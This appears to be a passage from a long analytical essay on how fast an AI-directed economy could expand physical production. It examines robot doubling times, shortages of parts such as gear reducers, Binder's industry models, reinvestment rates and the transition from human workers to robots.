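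Capital would not stay fixed for long, because some of the new workers would build machines. If the stock of machines doubled, the 5.5-fold increase would become 8.6-fold, and if it quadrupled, the increase would reach the full twelvefold. Running existing plants for more hours would help in the meantime. A tenfold rise is thus more plausible after a long building boom than in the first year or two of AI direction.

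Jones and Tonetti call scarce inputs "weak links" because even an infinite amount of everything else can't make up for them when the elasticity of substitution is below 1. In their model, the weak links are tasks that people still do, and these keep growth slow for decades even as machines improve rapidly. Binder is less worried about such tasks because, he argues, if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. His argument assumes that machines do the other 19 tasks, but those machines are mostly missing in the human-labor phase, so equipment is the weak link.

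Equipment matters even more when industry grows quickly. Shulman explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a company normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years. For industry to double in one year, most of the return has to come in that year, which could raise the capital cost of each product tenfold. A product that normally costs $60 in labor and $40 in capital would then need $400 in capital, and even free labor would cut the total by only 13 percent. Shulman expects larger scale, better designs and cheap AI thinking to offset the increase.

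### Ten million robots a year need few workers

Robot assembly needs very few workers compared with the number who could switch jobs. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. At 2,000 builders per plant, construction would take 40,000 people. Running the plants would take another 40,000 if they were staffed like battery factories, or 80,000 to 120,000 if staffed like car plants.

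The number of operators could be much higher. Agility plans to have 500 people in the 70,000 square feet of RoboFab, and the same density across 110 million square feet would mean almost 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière note that this estimate ignores economies of scale. Even 800,000 is fewer than the 966,000 people who now make motor vehicles and parts in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It is also about 4 percent of the 20.5 million who would join the manual workforce if it doubled.

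AI coaching on the assembly line would free few workers. By Denain and Rivière's main estimate, doubling every operator's productivity would free 20,000 to 60,000 of them, in an economy that had just gained 20 million manual workers. Coaching wouldn't open the plants sooner either, because most assembly jobs need no advanced skills and companies could train their staff while they built the factories.

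These counts exclude suppliers, whose work is harder to learn, and don't cover how long construction takes. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint, although Chinese projects usually take ten to twelve. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an old one is faster. Ford refitted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant for electric cars in eight to ten months.

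Putting up a factory building is often easier than getting it ready for production. Engineers have to install precision equipment, prove that it works to the required tolerance and develop a reliable process, a stage known as commissioning. Binder expects people to remain useful longest in fitting out the building, which includes running power, pipes and ducts and connecting the machines. This work is finer and more varied than building the shell, where excavators, concrete pumps and cranes already do much of the heavy work. It also seems best suited to AI-directed workers, because electricians' knowledge is scarce and AI could give a novice some of it through a headset.

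### Gears run out before workers do

A finished factory can still sit idle for lack of parts. Denain and Rivière estimated how many humanoids the world could make each year if robot makers bought the entire current supply of each component. Dividing 10 million by each of those limits gives the factor by which the supply of that component would have to grow.

| Component | Humanoids a year from current supply | Growth needed for 10 million a year |
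|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| High-resolution encoders, which track a joint's position | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7 times |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million each | 4 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7 times |
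| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2 times |

Other industries will keep buying these parts, so the real limits are lower. But public data on motors, screws and sensors are patchy, and manufacturers probably make more of them than Denain and Rivière could find. Cameras, bearings and wiring would not limit production. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them.

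Reducers run out first. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers, in joints that carry heavy loads such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so each type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Redesigning the robot to use fewer of one type may not raise that limit. Putting robots on wheels, for example, would save many planetary reducers, but manufacturers could still run out of cycloidal ones at the same level of production.

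Manufacturers were making humanoids at a rate of 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026, three doublings short of that limit of 500,000. At the recent pace of one doubling every seven months, they would reach it around the middle of 2028. Tesla's Fremont line alone, at its planned output of a million robots a year, would need twice the world's current supply of both types if its robots used the same mix.

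For parts like these, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, and the production function becomes a simple minimum:

robots a year = the smallest of (factory capacity, planetary reducers / 6, cycloidal reducers / 4, and so on for every part)

If there are only enough reducers for 500,000 robots, doubling the number of assembly workers or making each one four times as productive still gives 500,000 robots. Once reducer makers increase their output two and a half times, torque sensors and encoders also limit production.

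Elsewhere, people can replace machines quite well. Workers still assemble most wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through a machine, because designs vary and manual labor has been cheaper than automation. Extra workers directed by AI could quickly expand harness production with little equipment. They could also build small drones, which don't need purpose-built factories. The main limits on drone production are propellers and possibly chips, and propellers are much easier to make than reducers. But workers can't file gears to micrometer tolerances by hand, and drones can't do most of the work that humanoids could.

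Suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think it is reasonable to expect at least twice the current reducer output by 2028 and four times by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock. If most of that growth came in the three years after the shock, suppliers would have to multiply their output by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, about as fast as American fighter production grew in the Second World War. Ordinary human managers would direct that expansion, so AI direction would have less of a shortage to overcome than current output suggests.

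### Which delays could AI shorten?

AI would also plan the construction, find suppliers and design around the shortages, which could reduce the delays. The difference between China and the West suggests there is room to build faster. A new factory takes at least two years in most Western countries but can take six to nine months in China. Concrete hardens at the same speed in both places, so most of the gap must come from permits, organization, and access to workers and suppliers. Closing the gap completely would make Western construction about three to four times as fast.

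Cutting factory construction from the usual ten to twelve months to six to nine would make it at most twice as fast, and AI advice can achieve only part of that gain, partly because governments issue the permits. In China's manufacturing clusters, reducer makers, robot assemblers and their customers also work close together and can test changes quickly, an advantage that an AI planner couldn't quickly reproduce in Ohio. There is less to gain in China, which makes nearly all of today's humanoids.

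Extra workers are more valuable on building sites than on assembly lines, because they allow construction to continue through the night. Todd expects early humanoids to build further factories around the clock, but people could do this before the robots arrive. Running three shifts on 20 sites would take about 120,000 builders instead of 40,000, a tiny share of the available workforce. It would be harder to find three times as many supervisors and keep dozens of trades out of each other's way, though AI direction is supposed to help with this sort of coordination. Construction wouldn't be three times as fast, since some jobs have to wait for others.

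Expanding suppliers could save more time than anything done in robot factories. Machinery makers in the United States employ only 1.1 million people, so doubling their staff would take about one in 15 office support workers. AI could coach novice machinists, find idle machine tools in small workshops and help firms that make ordinary gears learn to make precise ones. But the new workers would need their own machine tools, which Binder expects to be scarce at the start of a boom. Toolmakers would have to build the first additional ones with existing machine tools, which other manufacturers would also be trying to buy or use.

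AI could also reduce the number of gear reducers each robot needs. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière warn that if other companies followed, demand for reducers could triple or more. Warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require such complex hands. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers by improving the software. If better control let each robot use half as many reducers, the same supply would be enough for twice as many robots, with no new factories or machinists.

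Some steps take a minimum amount of time no matter who plans them. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, although crews can start working on it sooner. Shipping a machine tool by sea takes weeks. A gear-cutting machine can cut only a limited number of gears a day, and the gears then need hardening in a furnace. Careful planning can overlap these steps, for example by shipping machines while the concrete floor cures, but it can't remove them.

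Durability tests may be the hardest delay to shorten for a new design. Proving that a gearbox lasts 5,000 hours under normal loads takes almost seven months of continuous running. Engineers can get an answer sooner by overloading it, and a very capable AI might predict wear well from a short test. But if the prediction were wrong, the factory could ship hundreds of thousands of robots before the first joints began to fail, and replacing those joints would use up scarce gears.

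## How fast would robots and factories double once they replace human workers?

While people do the physical work, production can only grow so far before it needs more people. Once robots do that work, growth depends on how quickly robots, machines and buildings can together produce more of the same. Davidson and Hadshar calculate this speed in two ways and Binder in a third, and all three methods give a doubling time of roughly a year. All three assume today's physical technology and cheap AI that can control a robot as well as people control their bodies.

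### Comparing factories with what they produce

The first method divides the value of a factory by the value it adds in a year. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion a year could produce the equivalent of a second factory in one year, and if it adds half as much, it needs two. Davidson and Hadshar apply this to all American manufacturing in 2022, with 5.4 units of physical capital and 2.6 units of yearly value added:

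5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Both figures appear in billions of dollars but must be in trillions. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis put manufacturing's value added at $2.79 trillion in 2022, according to Opportimes' *Manufacturing Industry and GDP in the United States*. Hotels and other lodging alone had $579 billion of buildings and equipment that year, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. The misprint doesn't affect the ratio, and using the Bureau's slightly higher figure for value added would shorten the doubling time only to 1.9 years.

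The formula omits two effects that partly offset each other. New machines start producing before the two years are up, so growth compounds. At a rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, the number of machines would double in 1.4 years. But machines also wear out, and if a tenth of them needed replacing every year, the rate would fall to 0.38 and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar's method gives a doubling time of about two years. They shorten this to "1 year or less" by assuming that superhuman AI management would cut it by a factor of 2 to 4. That assumption relies on the same productivity gap between plants as their tenfold estimate, and the trials of better management found much smaller gains.

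### How soon a robot pays for itself

The second method estimates how long a robot would take to earn back its price. An American laborer earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot would produce six times as much, because it would work three times the hours and, with AI directing it, match the best workers, who are twice as productive as average. A $100,000 robot that produces $240,000 a year would pay for itself in five months.

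Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen this doubling time for two reasons. First, as Shulman described, if robots double every year, a factory has to pay for itself in one year instead of about ten, which makes the factory's cost per robot ten times as high. Second, building factories faster costs more. A factory now takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would require building one in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think both problems fade at a doubling time of around two years, so they settle on one to two years. Finally, they suppose that half the cost of a robot pays for human thinking work, which AI would do almost for free, and this lowers their estimate to about a year or less.

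That last step is too generous. Suppose $40,000 of the robot's price pays for factories and machines and $60,000 for everything else. With a doubling time of *T* years, the robot has to earn

240,000 × *T* = 60,000 + 40,000 × 10/*T*

which gives a *T* of 1.4 years. If AI saves $50,000 of the $60,000, the doubling time falls only to 1.3 years, because factories now account for most of the cost. It falls to 0.9 years if AI also halves the cost of the factories. The one-year result therefore requires cheap labor at the companies that make the machines and put up the buildings, and not only at the robot maker.

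Payback time is also a poor measure of how fast an economy can grow. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock and pays for itself in six weeks. The economy still takes about a year to double, because the robot needs a building, a lathe and electricity before it can produce anything. Davidson and Hadshar give the payback method less weight than the first.

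### An economy of steel mills and machine shops

Binder's method covers every industry the robots would need. It calculates the self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which an economy's machines and buildings can produce more of themselves if all output is reinvested.

A made-up economy with only two industries, steel mills and machine shops, shows how this works. Its robots count as machines, and it makes 100 machines a year.

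- The machine shops need 60 machines to do this.
- Each new machine contains 2 tons of steel, so the mills have to make 200 tons, which takes another 60 machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year, so 12 of the new ones are replacements.

The economy has 120 machines and gains 88 a year:

growth rate = 88/120 ≈ 0.73 a year
doubling time = 0.69/0.73 ≈ 0.95 years, or about 11 months

This economy can grow this fast only if half its machines are in the mills. Moving more of them to the shops would make it run out of steel, while moving more to the mills would produce more steel than the shops could use. Today's economy has far too few mines, mills and machine shops to grow at its maximum rate, so Binder's results describe an economy that has already shifted toward these industries.

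Longer working hours raise the growth rate. If the same 120 machines made 140 new ones a year, the rate would be 128/120, or 1.07. Delays lower the growth rate, because the economy grows before a new machine starts work, so the machine adds a smaller share to it. A delay of *d* years multiplies the contribution of new machines by e^(−*gd*), where *g* is the growth rate. If each machine took three months to install, growth would fall from 0.73 to 0.61.

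In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries, using government tables for 2017. In matrix form it is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *A* gives the goods that each industry uses up, *D* the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and *B* the stock of machines and buildings it needs. The self-reproduction rate is the one value of *g* at which all the industries can grow together. Binder counts about $34 trillion of capital, including roads, water systems and public power plants.

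He then adds the cost of replacing the workers. A $30,000 robot does the physical work of about four full-time employees, and $425,000 of data center does the cognitive work of about 130. These costs are small compared with the cost of the factories. At today's working hours, the economy would double in 1.2 years under his central cost estimates, and in 2.1 years even if robots and computing cost ten times as much.

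### Binder's growth rates

Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor, plants run as they do now | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computing at central cost | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Round-the-clock staffing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mines and oil wells need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
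| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

American plants report that in a national emergency they could staff around the clock, with normal pauses for maintenance. Robots might do better. If every plant ran every hour of the week, the growth rate after delays would be 0.95 per year and the economy would double in nine months.

The delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so a six-month average corresponds to about a year of building. Growth would still be rapid with much longer delays. If they averaged two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the growth rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.46, which means doubling in a year and a half.

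In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder notes that consumer goods and most services would essentially vanish from an economy growing this fast. Machinery would make up 17 percent of its output, compared with 1 percent today, and construction almost 20 percent.

American data don't seem unusually favorable. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data. Excluding Britain and Ireland, where he distrusts the figures, the results range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France. He found no reliable data for China but told a reader he would expect somewhat faster growth there, since Chinese industry uses more labor and less machinery.

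The agreement among the three methods is less impressive than it first appears, because two of them are closely related. Davidson and Hadshar credit the comparison of capital with output to Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did much of the early work behind Binder's series. That comparison is close to a one-industry version of Binder's model, and both rely on the same official records of the value of factories and machines. If those records understate how much equipment a factory needs, both methods overestimate how fast robots and factories would double.

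### How much would people reinvest?

The share of output that is consumed rather than reinvested affects doubling time more than anything else in the table. In the forum discussion of the note, Davidson conceded that his and Hadshar's calculation assumes full reinvestment, whereas people today reinvest only about 20 percent of output. If that continued, he said, doublings would take five times as long.

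Even a doubling time five times as long is optimistic, because some reinvested machines would go to replacements. In the economy of mills and machine shops, reinvesting 20 percent would put 20 of every 100 new machines back into production. Twelve of those would replace worn-out machines, leaving eight to add to a stock of 120. The stock would grow by less than 7 percent a year and take more than ten years to double, instead of 11 months.

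Binder's last row comes from a standard economic model, named after Frank Ramsey, of how much a society should save:

growth rate = (*g* − ρ) / η

Here *g* is the maximum growth rate, ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a ρ of 0.10 and an η of 1.5, the economy grows at (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5 ≈ 0.33, which is in line with his result and a little over half the maximum rate. The 2.2-year estimate therefore already assumes that people save far more than they do now.

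He expects reinvestment to rise for two reasons. It is low today partly because extra factories would have no workers to run them, and robots would remove that limit. Anyone who saved too little would also fall behind competitors. If two equal countries could grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the production after two years. In his August summary, he calculated that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This is a little faster than 2.2 years because he starts from a higher maximum rate.

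A reader of Part 1 asked who would want all these goods, since nobody buys a car every other day. Another reader answered that arms races and grand ideological projects can absorb any amount of production. The first reader thought this was possible but very different from ordinary economic growth. That seems right, so the doubling time depends on what governments and owners want as well as on engineering.

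This may also explain an inconsistency in Forethought's note. The main text gives "on the order of a year" for the first robot doublings, while the supporting appendix concludes with "a few years." The longer figure is the better guide for a society that keeps consuming a large part of its output. Vasco Grilo made a related criticism of Binder, whose 2026 interview with Moorhouse, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he shared on a forum. He thinks Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

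### Factories designed for robots

Binder's first estimates assume American production methods of 2017, which suit expensive human workers. In the third part of his series, he lets the methods change, and his central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

The best-supported change is to remove everything that exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. This raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88, with delays included. Better management, cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and using more robots in place of other equipment raise it to between 1.3 and 1.4, but Binder is less sure of these changes. The upper figure, for instance, depends on how much cheaper engineers could make each kind of equipment, and those limits are guesses from Anthropic's model Claude that aren't based on measurements.

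He gets to 1.7 or 1.8 by using older production methods. American factories in 1947 used more workers and fewer machines for each ton of steel, which is worthwhile when robots are cheap. For each of 97 goods, his model uses the best method from five different years, but the model can't show that a modern factory could combine those methods.

These higher rates leave out resource depletion and again assume full reinvestment. Under the same saving formula, rates of 1 to 2 a year fall to 0.6 to 1.3, or a doubling every 7 to 14 months.

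### Mines, solar panels and interest rates

One critic in the forum discussion argued that mining expands far too slowly to support such fast doubling. Exploring a deposit and showing that it is worth mining takes more than ten years, planning and permits take another 1.8 years, and construction takes 2.6. Davidson replied that companies could start enough mines now to meet the demand they expect in three years, and so build eight times as many in each cycle. A three-year construction time would therefore not limit them to a three-year doubling time.

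The reply works for construction, but at a higher cost. Money tied up in a mine for an average of a year and a half costs 2.8 times as much in an economy that doubles every year. Even if metal and mineral mines needed five times as much capital, the growth rate in Binder's model would fall only from 0.79 to about 0.7.

Davidson's answer applies less to the ten years of exploration, so the first doublings would have to rely on known deposits. Known copper deposits would be enough for one doubling of the world economy. People have mined about 800 million tons, nearly all of it still in use, and known reserves are 980 million tons. But 800 million tons is 35 times what mines now produce in a year, so the world's whole stock of machines and buildings can't double in a year until mining grows enormously, although a small robot economy inside it could.

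Energy is a harder constraint than metal. Another reader pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make it, and he considered this payback time a hard limit on how fast a solar-powered factory could copy itself. The limit is a little looser than that, because panels can help make new panels as soon as they are running. If all their energy went into new panels, they would double in 0.69 times the payback time, or 8 months to 2.8 years. If half of it went into everything else the economy makes, doubling would take 1.4 to 5.5 years. A third participant answered that duckweed doubles in days, so no law of physics requires such long payback times. That argument applies to future technology, not to the panels that factories can make now.

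Binder estimates that building enough capital to double the world economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, out of about 1,500 billion that remain. Coal and gas would last much longer but would greatly damage the climate. At projected 2030 prices, a fully electric economy would grow at 0.50 a year on nuclear power or 0.45 on solar power with four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.79 on fossil fuels. These rates exclude construction delays. When a reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for reliable power, Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive. In his August summary, he puts the doubling time of an electrified economy "closer to two years than one," which is more realistic than 1.2 years for growth that lasts beyond the first doubling or two.

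The critic who brought up mines also asked how anyone would finance them if AI raised interest rates sharply. Davidson agreed that capital would cost more, but he expected companies to respond by building less durable equipment and making it with machines they already own. High interest rates are also more a result of fast growth than a separate obstacle to it. Investors would demand 60 percent a year only if they could earn that much elsewhere by building robots and factories. Such rates would stop slow projects, but Binder's adjustment for delays already accounts for most of that effect.

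Chips are the least examined of these constraints. One reader of Part 1 thought that doubling the production of the most advanced chips every year might be the main bottleneck. Binder doubted it, since chips are a small part of the capital needed in the economy he models, and a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. He admitted that he hadn't looked into it in detail, and that the problem might not show up in his data because chipmaking is counted as part of a larger industry.

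### Do the doublings get faster?

All these rates hold technology fixed, but many industries follow an experience curve, a regular fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production, much as Todd assumed for robots. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots and factories become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. They have no reliable curve for robots, so they collected figures from other industries:

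| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |

They conclude that the stock of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. The figure for chips is an outlier partly because it is based on research spending instead of units produced. A reader noted that, by the usual curve, chip costs fall 20 to 30 percent per doubling, so they would halve after about two doublings.

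Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 6 years

If the growth rate doubled after every doubling, the total time would approach two years, and if it doubled after every five doublings, ten years. Physical limits would slow real growth long before the end of the series. The first few doublings take up half the total time, so a slow start lengthens it considerably. With a first doubling of 2.2 years, the total rises from six years to 13.

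The step from cheaper robots to faster growth is the weak point. In Binder's model, making robots and computing free raises the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85, because they are such a small part of the economy. Steel, machine tools and buildings would have to get cheaper too, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a slower curve for any of these could limit overall growth. Binder also found that the self-reproduction rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because most progress in manufacturing replaced workers with additional machines. Once labor is cheap, engineers would have good reason to economize on machinery instead, but the existing curves don't measure how quickly they would succeed.

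Daniel Kokotajlo, a coauthor of the scenario *AI 2027*, thought Davidson and Hadshar's curves were too slow for another reason. He argued that they reflect human learning, and that a superintelligent AI should need fewer doublings to halve the cost because it would learn more from each robot. Davidson expected a one-time gain instead. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, it would reach any given cost with a tenth as many robots, but costs would still fall at the same rate with each doubling. Davidson saw no reason for AI's advantage over people to keep growing, from 10 times to more than 1,000 times, as a permanently steeper curve would imply.

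Kokotajlo asked Davidson whether a robot company run by mediocre ten-year-olds would need only ten times as many robots to match Tesla's costs. Davidson thought the children would eventually stop improving. Kokotajlo replied that this is how an advantage becomes extreme. For example, modern engineers can build a rope bridge correctly at the first attempt, where an ancient culture might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson allowed that people might hit a ceiling that AI would not, and that AI might discover better ways of learning, much as people discovered the scientific method.

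They didn't settle the question, but the answer may matter little in the first years. Learning ten times as much per robot is like starting 3.3 doublings further along the curve. If three doublings double the growth rate, that head start makes the initial rate 2.1 times as high and cuts the six-year limit to 2.8 years. With no head start, a steeper curve that needed half as many doublings to double the growth rate would cut the limit to three years.

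## How long would the handover from people to robots take?

An economy that could double every year would not double in its first year, because it would start with the wrong mix of industries. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder found that primary metals would make up 6.7 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, compared with 0.6 percent in the United States today. Machinery's share would be 16 times what it is today, so machinery makers would have to double four times relative to everything else before the economy could grow at its self-reproduction rate.

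The earlier example of steel mills and machine shops shows how slow the start could be. Suppose its 120 machines belong to an economy of 1,000 machines, and the other 880 make consumer goods. The mills and shops still make 100 machines a year. But a tenth of the 1,000 machines wear out each year, so all the new machines go to replacing them and the economy doesn't grow.

If the mills and shops run longer hours and make 140 machines a year, they have 40 left over to expand with. When they own *K* machines,

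yearly growth of *K* = (140/120) × *K* − 0.1 × *K* − 88

where the 88 are replacements for the consumer-goods factories. The total number of machines rises 7 percent in the first year, 19 percent in the second, 47 percent in the third and 93 percent in the fourth. The first doubling takes 3.1 years and the second takes only one.

### Binder's model of the transition

Binder did a similar calculation for the United States. He used 71 industries instead of the 398 in his long-run estimates, because the larger version took too long to solve. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how hard to run each industry and how much new equipment to build for it, within two limits:

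output ≤ what the installed equipment can produce
investment ≤ output − materials used up − replacements − consumption

Binder holds consumption at today's level, so the boom doesn't require people to consume less. Over a long enough period, the best plan is nearly the same whether the planner ultimately wants electricity or shoes. The economy first moves to the fastest-growing mix of industries, then switches to the desired product near the end.

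Industries grow at different speeds, so the economy has no single doubling date. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and gas utilities are the slowest of the industries that growth requires, since they are already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Every other industry needs energy, so Binder measures growth by energy output.

| Working hours | Energy output doubles | Quadruples | Reaches eight times today's |
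|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Round the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Even 4.3 years would be a big change. According to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), American utilities produced 8.7 percent more in September 2026 than a year earlier. At that rate, output would double in about eight years. But their capacity grew only 3.1 percent, and the rest of the increase came from using existing plants more heavily. At 3.1 percent a year, capacity would take 23 years to double.

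For the first table of results, Binder assumes that new equipment starts work immediately and that people consume no more than they do now. The next table adds construction delays and limits how much of its output the economy invests. This second table shows how many years energy output takes to double with round-the-clock operation.

| Largest share of output invested | No delay | Average delay of six months | Average delay of one year |
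|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

He considers four to five years most plausible. With half of output invested and a six-month delay, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Investing more than about 70 percent doesn't help, because the industries that make machinery and buildings can't expand any faster.

Converting existing factories doesn't help much either. Binder let the planner tear down or repurpose any of the country's roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, and this saved a few months at most. Most of those assets make things people need, and much of the rest is housing. Shulman and Todd expect far more from conversion, but they are counting robots, and a converted car plant could make robots sooner without adding any power stations.

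The model probably makes the start look too easy because it treats all machinery as one industry. It counts a tractor plant as capacity for making machine tools, and it leaves out the shortage of gear reducers for humanoids.

Waiting lists raise a similar problem. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder leaves the multi-year backlogs for turbines and transformers out of his long-run growth rates because they reflect queued orders, not the time it takes to build the equipment. That makes sense once an economy has shifted to its fastest-growing mix of industries, but manufacturers would still face those backlogs during the handover.

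Two other simplifications make the model's ramp-up too slow. Binder's planner uses 2017 production methods throughout and starts from today's economy. By the time AGI arrives, companies may already have built many more automated factories and the machinery to equip them.

### How many robots, and when?

With round-the-clock operation, the number of robots passes 20 million around year 4 and reaches hundreds of millions by year 8. If each robot matches four full-time workers, 20 million robots could do the work of 80 million people. About 60 million Americans now have manual or service jobs, although a larger economy would need more labor than that.

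Binder notes that his count is broadly in line with Denain and Rivière's estimates. If demand surges when manufacturers are making 200,000 humanoids a year, the middle of Denain and Rivière's plausible range is 7.5 million a year three years later. A fourth year of growth at the same rate would bring total production to about 21 million. The match is less reassuring than it looks because their figure covers the whole world and Binder's covers only the United States. Chinese companies make nearly all of today's humanoids, so American production would have to catch up first.

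Binder's year 0 also comes after the start of the human-labor phase, because he assumes a mature, fully automated economy from the first day. The four to five years therefore measure how long such an economy takes to double its energy output, not how long AI would depend on human workers. Binder acknowledges that a real transition could start more slowly, while investors change course and builders learn automated construction.

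### Night shifts before the robots arrive

Even so, the model gives a rough idea of what people could contribute. Until there are many robots, only people could keep the mills and machine shops running at night. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could take those shifts, with AI telling them what to do. In his August summary, Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, which would make it profitable to run factories when they would otherwise sit idle.

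Running plants around the clock shortens the first doubling from 4.3 years to 2.4, so extra shifts could save at most about 23 months. They would probably save much less, because many plants also leave machines idle during the hours they already staff. In Binder's long-run model, fully using those machines raises the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.72 a year without adding hours. Adding night and weekend shifts then raises it to 0.79, which accounts for 30 percent of the total gain. If these shifts also account for 30 percent of the time saved, they save about seven months. Binder didn't split the transition this way, so this is only a rough estimate.

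Night shifts would add little to energy production, since utilities already run about 140 of the week's 168 hours. But the Federal Reserve calculates that utilities used only 73.8 percent of their capacity in September. Using all of it would produce 36 percent more energy, over a third of the way to the first doubling. Utilities keep some of that capacity for peak demand, such as on hot afternoons, but factories working at night could use it when demand is normally low.

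Metal plants have less room to speed up than most. According to *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)*, the Census Bureau compares actual production with what plants estimate they could make in an emergency. The bureau's *Survey of Plant Capacity* (2007) found that metal producers were already making 69 percent of their emergency output in 2005, while furniture makers were making 42 percent. Running at emergency levels would have multiplied furniture output by 2.4 and metal output by about 1.45. These figures are old, but they suggest that some of the industries most needed for a robot boom would gain the least from extra shifts.

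Construction has more room to add hours, because crews work about 40 hours a week. Running every American building site around the clock would take 4.2 times as many builders, or 25 million more people. The country has enough office workers to fill those jobs, but many sites would run out of cranes or materials first.

American industry reached the limits of human labor in the Second World War. Manufacturers lengthened the working week by about eight hours, and by 1943 employers and officials thought it could not get longer without losing efficiency. Fewer people were also arriving from farms and small towns. AI would free office workers for factory jobs, so plants could add whole shifts instead of lengthening existing ones.

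### The last tasks left to people

Robots would take over some kinds of manual work much sooner than others. Binder divides the manual work in a self-expanding industrial economy into factory jobs (50 percent), outdoor work such as construction (32 percent), and maintenance and repair (18 percent). He expects factory jobs to go first, because engineers control the surroundings and can remove most surprises. Outdoor machines have to move around and withstand weather and dirt, but much of their work needs little dexterity.

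Repair is harder to automate because every breakdown is different, and the broken part is often in a cramped space that designers laid out for human hands. Binder expects people to keep several kinds of work longest:

- **Wiring.** Machines can cut, strip and splice cables, but none can lay out a complete wiring harness. Laboratory robots are only beginning to put single wires into clamps.
- **Blind work by feel.** A technician may have to reach behind a flange to plug in a connector, or find a screw deep inside a cabinet. Today's robot grippers have almost no sense of touch.
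- **Repairs in old plants.** Owners might scrap some of this equipment, but for the rest it could stay cheaper to employ people.

Binder guesses that if companies had to automate everything today, they would be unable to automate a few percent of tasks, and robots could do a larger share only awkwardly. He did not go through construction tasks one by one to see which ones machines can already do.

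People could do the remaining tasks during the build-out. In Binder's construction example, today's workforce could build ten times as much if machines took over nine tenths of the labor.

That margin would not last long in a fast-growing economy. At one doubling a year, construction would grow tenfold in 3.3 years. If people did only 3 percent of the work, construction could grow for five years, to 33 times its original size, before it needed more workers. Workers from other industries could extend the margin, but electricians and repair technicians would do much of the remaining work, and they could run short sooner. Coaching beginners in these trades might therefore be useful long after robots had taken over the assembly lines.

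Engineers could also remove many of the difficult tasks. They can build a whole power room in a factory and ship it to the site ready to connect. Airlines and data centers already replace a failed module and repair it later on a workbench, where access is easy. *Toward deep automation* argues that the hardest tasks to automate are among the least important, because they are infrequent. It predicts that most labor savings will come from AI that designs specialized production machines. That is a good argument about total labor, but a whole factory can still sit idle until someone makes a rare repair.

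### Do robots need hands like ours?

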